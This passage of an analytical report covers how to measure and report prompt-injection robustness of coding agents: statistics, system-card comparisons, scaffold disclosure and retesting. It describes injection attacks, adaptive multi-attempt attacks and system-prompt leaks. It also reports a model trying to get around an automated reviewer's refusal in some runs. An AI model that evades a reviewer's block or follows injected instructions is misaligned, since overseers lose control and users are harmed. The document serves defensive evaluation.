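A paired study needs about 860 cases for an 80% chance of showing that two configurations are equivalent within 5 percentage points, if their true overall rates are equal but their outcomes differ in a quarter of cases. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has tables of such sample sizes, but its formula gives only a 60% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, so the sample sizes should be about 1.4 times as large.

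Singh also shows that systems with similar totals can differ on many individual questions. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on a maths test but disagreed on almost 18% of the questions. Codex Desktop and Cursor had identical totals in IssueTrojanBench. Checking whether the same malicious issues succeeded in both would show whether the scaffolds behaved alike on that benchmark or each had weaknesses that the other lacked.

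### When no attack succeeds

An observed rate of zero has an uncertainty too. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an agent with no failures in 300 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. The rule slightly overstates this upper limit for small samples. After no failures in 20 trials, it gives 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) calculates an exact limit of 13.9%.

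Wei and colleagues write that Sonnet 4.6 has a "hard boundary" against forwarding credentials and against destructive actions, because the attack success rate was 0% for both. Each figure comes from about 15 cases, so the true rate could be as high as 18%. Majority voting weakens the evidence further, since an attack that worked once in three tries would count as a failure. If all the cases were equally hard, a single attempt could succeed up to 27% of the time. They also report that they never got Sonnet 4.6 to do either while designing the attacks, which is some support, but they don't say how many times they tried.

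Comparing two scaffolds on rare failures is even harder. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 independent cases per configuration, and detecting one between 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 23,500. Sabotage rates may be lower than that, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that below some rate, no affordable number of clean runs is informative evidence of safety.

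The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If an agent does no harm in 300 runs that repeat ten old attacks, a new attack could still succeed more than 1% of the time. The 1% limit also may not hold in real use if the model identified the runs as possible tests.

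## What should vendors and evaluators report?

Even a large, carefully analysed study is hard to use if its report leaves out which scaffold the agent used, what the agent had permission to do or how many tries the attacker got. Vendors publish many of their safety results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models.

### Current system cards

Two cards from September 2026 allow a partial comparison between vendors because they report results on nearly the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's card, published two days later, covers GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have since released newer models. The security company Gray Swan built the test from about 1,800 prompt injections that people had written for its public competitions, choosing ones that transferred well between models. The agents encountered the injections while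 coding, using other tools or operating a graphical desktop.

The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Reported by | Safeguards during the test | All scenarios | Coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | misuse filters on, special injection defences off | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | on, without details | 8.5% | not given |
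| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | public service, safeguards unknown | 9.2% | not given |

Neither company names the scaffold in its account of this test, so the results can't rank Claude Code against Codex. They are better evidence of how the models, as each company serves them, handle a fixed set of attacks. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is probably real, because 1.0% and 8.5% are far apart and the attack sets are almost the same size (1,804 and 1,810). Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are too close to rank.

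Anthropic's misuse filters complicate the comparison. When one blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. That happened in roughly half of the coding runs, so the 0.3% describes the two models together. Anthropic concludes that the substitution did no harm, since attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. But one success is also compatible with a true rate of 0.34% for Opus 4.8, more than four times Fable 5.1's measured rate. The two groups of runs also may not be comparable, because which model answered depended on the filters. Still, the test reflects what customers get, since the same substitution happens for them. Nobody outside Anthropic could have interpreted the result without the published fallback rate.

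Anthropic also tests against attackers that adapt. *Gray Swan*, an online company profile, describes a tool called Shade that makes up to 200 attempts to attack a model in a coding environment. Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates for adaptive attacks in coding of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Reports should state whether such rates are per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, 200 attempts would break about 56% of scenarios, whereas a rate of 0.41% per scenario would mean that the attacker almost always failed even with 200 attempts.

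Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, from February, avoided this problem by giving separate results for each number of attempts, kind of environment and safeguard setting. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

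Both companies have named the scaffold in other tests. In 2025, OpenAI built an injection test for the Codex environment, and GPT-5-Codex and the earlier codex-1 each ignored 98% of the attacks. Anthropic's September card includes a test of harmful requests in Claude Code, with its standard tools and system prompt. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the 61 requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. Both models used the same scaffold, so it can't explain the gap, which is only about four requests.

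OpenAI also shows how to report the effect of one safeguard, a written policy on when the agent must ask the user. It measured unintended actions in simulated office work with and without the policy. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Users get the policy by default, so the lower rates are relevant to them, while developers who plan to use a model without it need the higher rates. Injection results for Codex and Claude Code with and without a given safeguard would be more useful than another overall average.

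### Official guidance and state law

Governments have so far influenced the tests more than what vendors must publish about scaffolds. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, helped create the Gray Swan benchmark. The center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had already published advice in January 2025 on testing for agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection. In the institute's tests, giving the attacker 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended repeated attempts, attacks adapted to the system under test, and separate results for each harmful task. These recommendations apply equally well to comparisons between scaffolds, but they are not binding.

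California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Anthropic lists in its compliance framework, bases developers' duties on their models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The act also targets very large risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A scaffold could matter to an assessment of such risks, but a company that loosened its coding agent's default permissions without changing the model probably wouldn't have to publish anything new under the act.

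### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a Harness Card, which describes the scaffold in seven layers. They want to make differences between scaffolds visible, not to standardise them. They designed the card for capability scores, so a safety version needs more information. In the table below, the second column summarises their fields and the third suggests additions.

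| Layer | Fields in the Harness Card | Additions for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | sandbox, file and network access, step and time limits | results of harmless actions that check those limits; programs outside the sandbox that read the project |
| Tools | tool list, descriptions, error messages | which tools fetch outside material; how the scaffold verifies plugins |
| Context | text limit, compression, retrieval, memory | untrusted files that load automatically, and who can write to them |
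| Scheduling | agent loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule | each subagent's tools and permissions |
| Observability | logs, traces, checkpoints | the exact text of each model call, and which model answered |
| Verification | output checks, self-checks, tests | any second model that reviews actions, and what it reads |
| Governance | permissions, allowed and forbidden actions, secrets, human approval | the default setting, the setting tested, and what an approval prompt displays |

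Reports should also include two entries that don't belong to any layer. One is the model provider's own filters, with the share of requests they blocked and the share that a fallback model answered. The other is the attack budget, meaning how many attempts the attacker had, what it could see after each one, and whether it could revise the attack.

A card can also include every heading and still leave out what a security tester needs. Zhang and colleagues fill in a compact example for the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment. The execution entry gives the container, the 50-step limit and the 120-second timeout, but not network access, which is on their own list of minimum disclosures. The whole governance entry is "Allowlist-oriented tool governance", so a reader can't tell which commands the agent could run.

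They also propose measures taken during a run, which need some adjustment for safety. One is context retention, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still in the model's input at each step. This is worth calculating separately for the user's restrictions, because an average made up mostly of file names could stay high after the one important prohibition had dropped out of the input.

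Recovery rate, another of their measures, is the chance that an agent returns to useful work within a given number of steps after something goes wrong. An agent whose command is blocked may "recover" by finding a way around the block. OpenAI tested for this with Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks certain commands. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. A safety report should count such attempts as failures.

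### One standard scaffold or each vendor's own?

Some evaluators prefer to use the same scaffold for every model rather than describe each scaffold. The research group Epoch AI, for example, recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. This locked-scaffold design ranks models without differences between scaffolds confounding the results, and testing ten models takes only ten configurations.

The main objection is that some models are built around a particular scaffold. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version optimised for coding in Codex, with better performance on long tasks through context compression. Testing it in a scaffold without compression would remove a feature OpenAI had prepared the model to use. Shared instructions can cause the same problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives specific advice on approval rules and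 on instructions written for earlier models, so a system prompt that works well for one model may not suit the next.

Zhang and colleagues accept using a standard scaffold as one valid method, but point out that any such scaffold has design choices that suit some models better than others. They add that using one hides improvements in scaffolds, and that vendors have commercial reasons not to converge on one. A more basic limitation for safety is that a standard scaffold leaves out the product's own sandbox, plugin installer and approval prompts, so a flaw like Plugin4Shell could never appear in the results.

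Testing only native scaffolds would let a vendor try several settings and publish the most flattering result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Naming the scaffold and settings before the test would help.

The better policy is to report both. Suppose vendors 1 and 2 have native scaffolds A and B, and both also test their models in a common scaffold C. With $y$ as the attack success rate, the gap between the products splits exactly into three parts:

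$$y(1,A)-y(2,B) = [y(1,C)-y(2,C)] + [y(1,A)-y(1,C)] + [y(2,C)-y(2,B)]$$

The first part is the gap between the models in the common scaffold. The other two are the changes for each model between the common scaffold and its own.

The poisoned-skill study by Ning and colleagues includes all the numbers this requires. On its rewriting attacks, Codex and Claude Code differ by 59.9 points. The two models differ by 10.5 points when both run in OpenCode. Moving GPT-5.4 from OpenCode to Codex adds 19.3 points to the gap, and moving Opus 4.7 from OpenCode to Claude Code adds another 30.1. Reporting only the OpenCode results would have made the products look fairly similar, while reporting only the native scaffold results would have suggested a very large difference between the models.

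This method can't separate a scaffold's general effect from how well it suits its own vendor's model. A crossed design could, but with five vendors it would require running all five models in all five native scaffolds and the common one. That takes 30 configurations, while this method needs 10.

### Minimum reports for three readers

The table gives the minimum for a buyer, a model developer and a scaffold developer.

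| Reader | Configurations to test | Results to publish beside the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | the product at its default settings, and at the loosest settings staff are likely to use | clean tasks completed, warnings that reached the user, success after repeated attempts |
| Model developer | competing models in one common scaffold, and each in its native scaffold | harmful actions the model proposed, including blocked ones; requests stopped by the provider's filters |
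| Scaffold developer | at least two models from different companies, with each safety control on and off | harmful actions that took effect when fed straight to the scaffold; clean tasks lost to each control |

All three reports also need the versions, the test dates, the number of independent cases and confidence intervals.

Here is a buyer's report for an invented product, Fernwood, running an invented model, Alder 2.

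| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Alder 2 (14 October snapshot) in Fernwood 4.2, tested 3 to 7 November |
| Default permissions | edits project files freely, asks before shell commands, can reach only package servers |
| Approvals in the test | a tester answered each prompt by written rules |
| Loaded automatically | AGENTS.md, names of installed skills, saved memory |
| Provider-side filters | on; an older model answered 6% of runs |
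| Attacks | 300 injections, each in a different repository, one run each |
| Clean tasks completed | 71% |
| Attacked runs that met the injection | 82% |
| Warnings that reached the user | 35% of attacked runs |
| ASR at default settings | 4.0% (95% interval 2.3% to 6.9%) |
| ASR with approvals off | 11.0% (7.9% to 15.0%) |
| ASR in OpenCode with approvals off | 15.0% (11.4% to 19.5%) |
| Default settings, up to 10 adaptive attempts | attacker succeeded in 19 of 100 repositories |

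A company whose developers will turn off the approval prompts should plan around the 11% figure rather than the 4%. If it expects someone to target Fernwood specifically, the 19% figure is more relevant than either. A team that wants to put Alder 2 in its own scaffold should treat the OpenCode figure as a rough guide at best.

### When to test again

The model and the scaffold often change together. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September, it also revised the system prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the two prompts and finds, for example, looser rules on when Claude may use bullet points. That edit is unlikely to affect security, but other edits could, and a customer who sees only the new model's name wouldn't know about them.

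The instructions can also grow quickly. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a leak of the system prompt and tool definitions for Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. Together they total 953,659 characters, compared with about 120,000 in a leak for Fable 5 five months earlier. The two leaks may not cover the same material, so the real growth could be smaller.

A full retest makes sense after any of these changes:

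- a new model snapshot, fallback model or action reviewer
- looser default permissions, or a change to the sandbox or the approval prompt
- a new kind of file, skill or memory that the scaffold loads automatically

Coding agents are updated too often for vendors to run a full test each time. For releases that don't get one, a vendor could rerun a fixed set of old attacks, including every attack that has ever succeeded, and feed a list of harmful actions straight into the scaffold. If the results are noticeably worse than before, the vendor would then run the full test. Providers can also change their filters without changing the product's version number, so the short test is worth repeating on a schedule even when nothing seems to have changed.

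The report should identify the exact snapshot and safeguard setting as well as the model's name. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2's research abilities on the day of its release, 9 November. But the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot that METR reached directly through Anthropic's API. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for later changes. The name can also be ambiguous because, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

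### Cost, secrecy and short-lived results

Companies that sell coding agents can afford this testing. Zhang and colleagues ran a grid of three models in three scaffolds, which took 1,800 runs and cost $216, or about 12 cents a run. More expensive models would raise that considerably. Their runs used about 145,000 tokens each, and Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so a run would cost about $1.16 if every token were billed at that price. The roughly 3,080 runs needed to detect a 10-point interaction would then cost about $3,600. This is a rough estimate, because output tokens cost more and attack runs may be longer or shorter. The larger expense is probably paying people to design the attacks and check the results, which a small open-source project might struggle to afford.

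Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some details. A vendor may have spent months refining its system prompt and not want competitors to copy it. But most of the proposed entries don't require publishing the prompt itself. A vendor can disclose that its agent loads AGENTS.md, or that a second model reviews shell commands, without publishing the instructions for either. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes whenever the text does, so outsiders can tell when a result is out of date. An outside evaluator could read the full text under a confidentiality agreement.

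What vendors withhold may not stay secret. Anthropic published a 31,881-character system prompt with Fable 5.2, but material about 30 times as long leaked. 凤凰网 reported that the leak came just over two hours after the model's release.

More disclosure could also help attackers, though the risk depends on what the vendor discloses. Anyone can already install a coding agent and find out its default permissions and which files it loads. But testers should hold back a working attack until the vendor has had time to fix the flaw. They should also keep some attacks permanently private, because vendors could train their models to resist the particular attacks that are published, which would inflate their scores. The choice of attacks can also distort scores in the opposite direction. Anthropic reports that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because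 people often tailored the attacks to them.

Results go out of date quickly, sometimes because the benchmark changes rather than the agent. In July, The Decoder reported success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gave rates of 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included the fallback model for the first time. Someone who compared Opus 5's July score with Fable 5.1's September score would conclude that the rate had halved, from 2.0% to 1.0%, but on the September version it fell by almost four-fifths, from 4.8%.

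Evaluators can avoid this problem by dating each version of a benchmark and rerunning some older models whenever they change it. Vendors can help by keeping their cards current. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in August, after the model's release. The card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated list of changes, including a correction to health results that came from a misconfigured test. A similar list of changes to permissions, prompts and filters in Codex or Claude Code would let customers see which published safety results still apply to the version they use.
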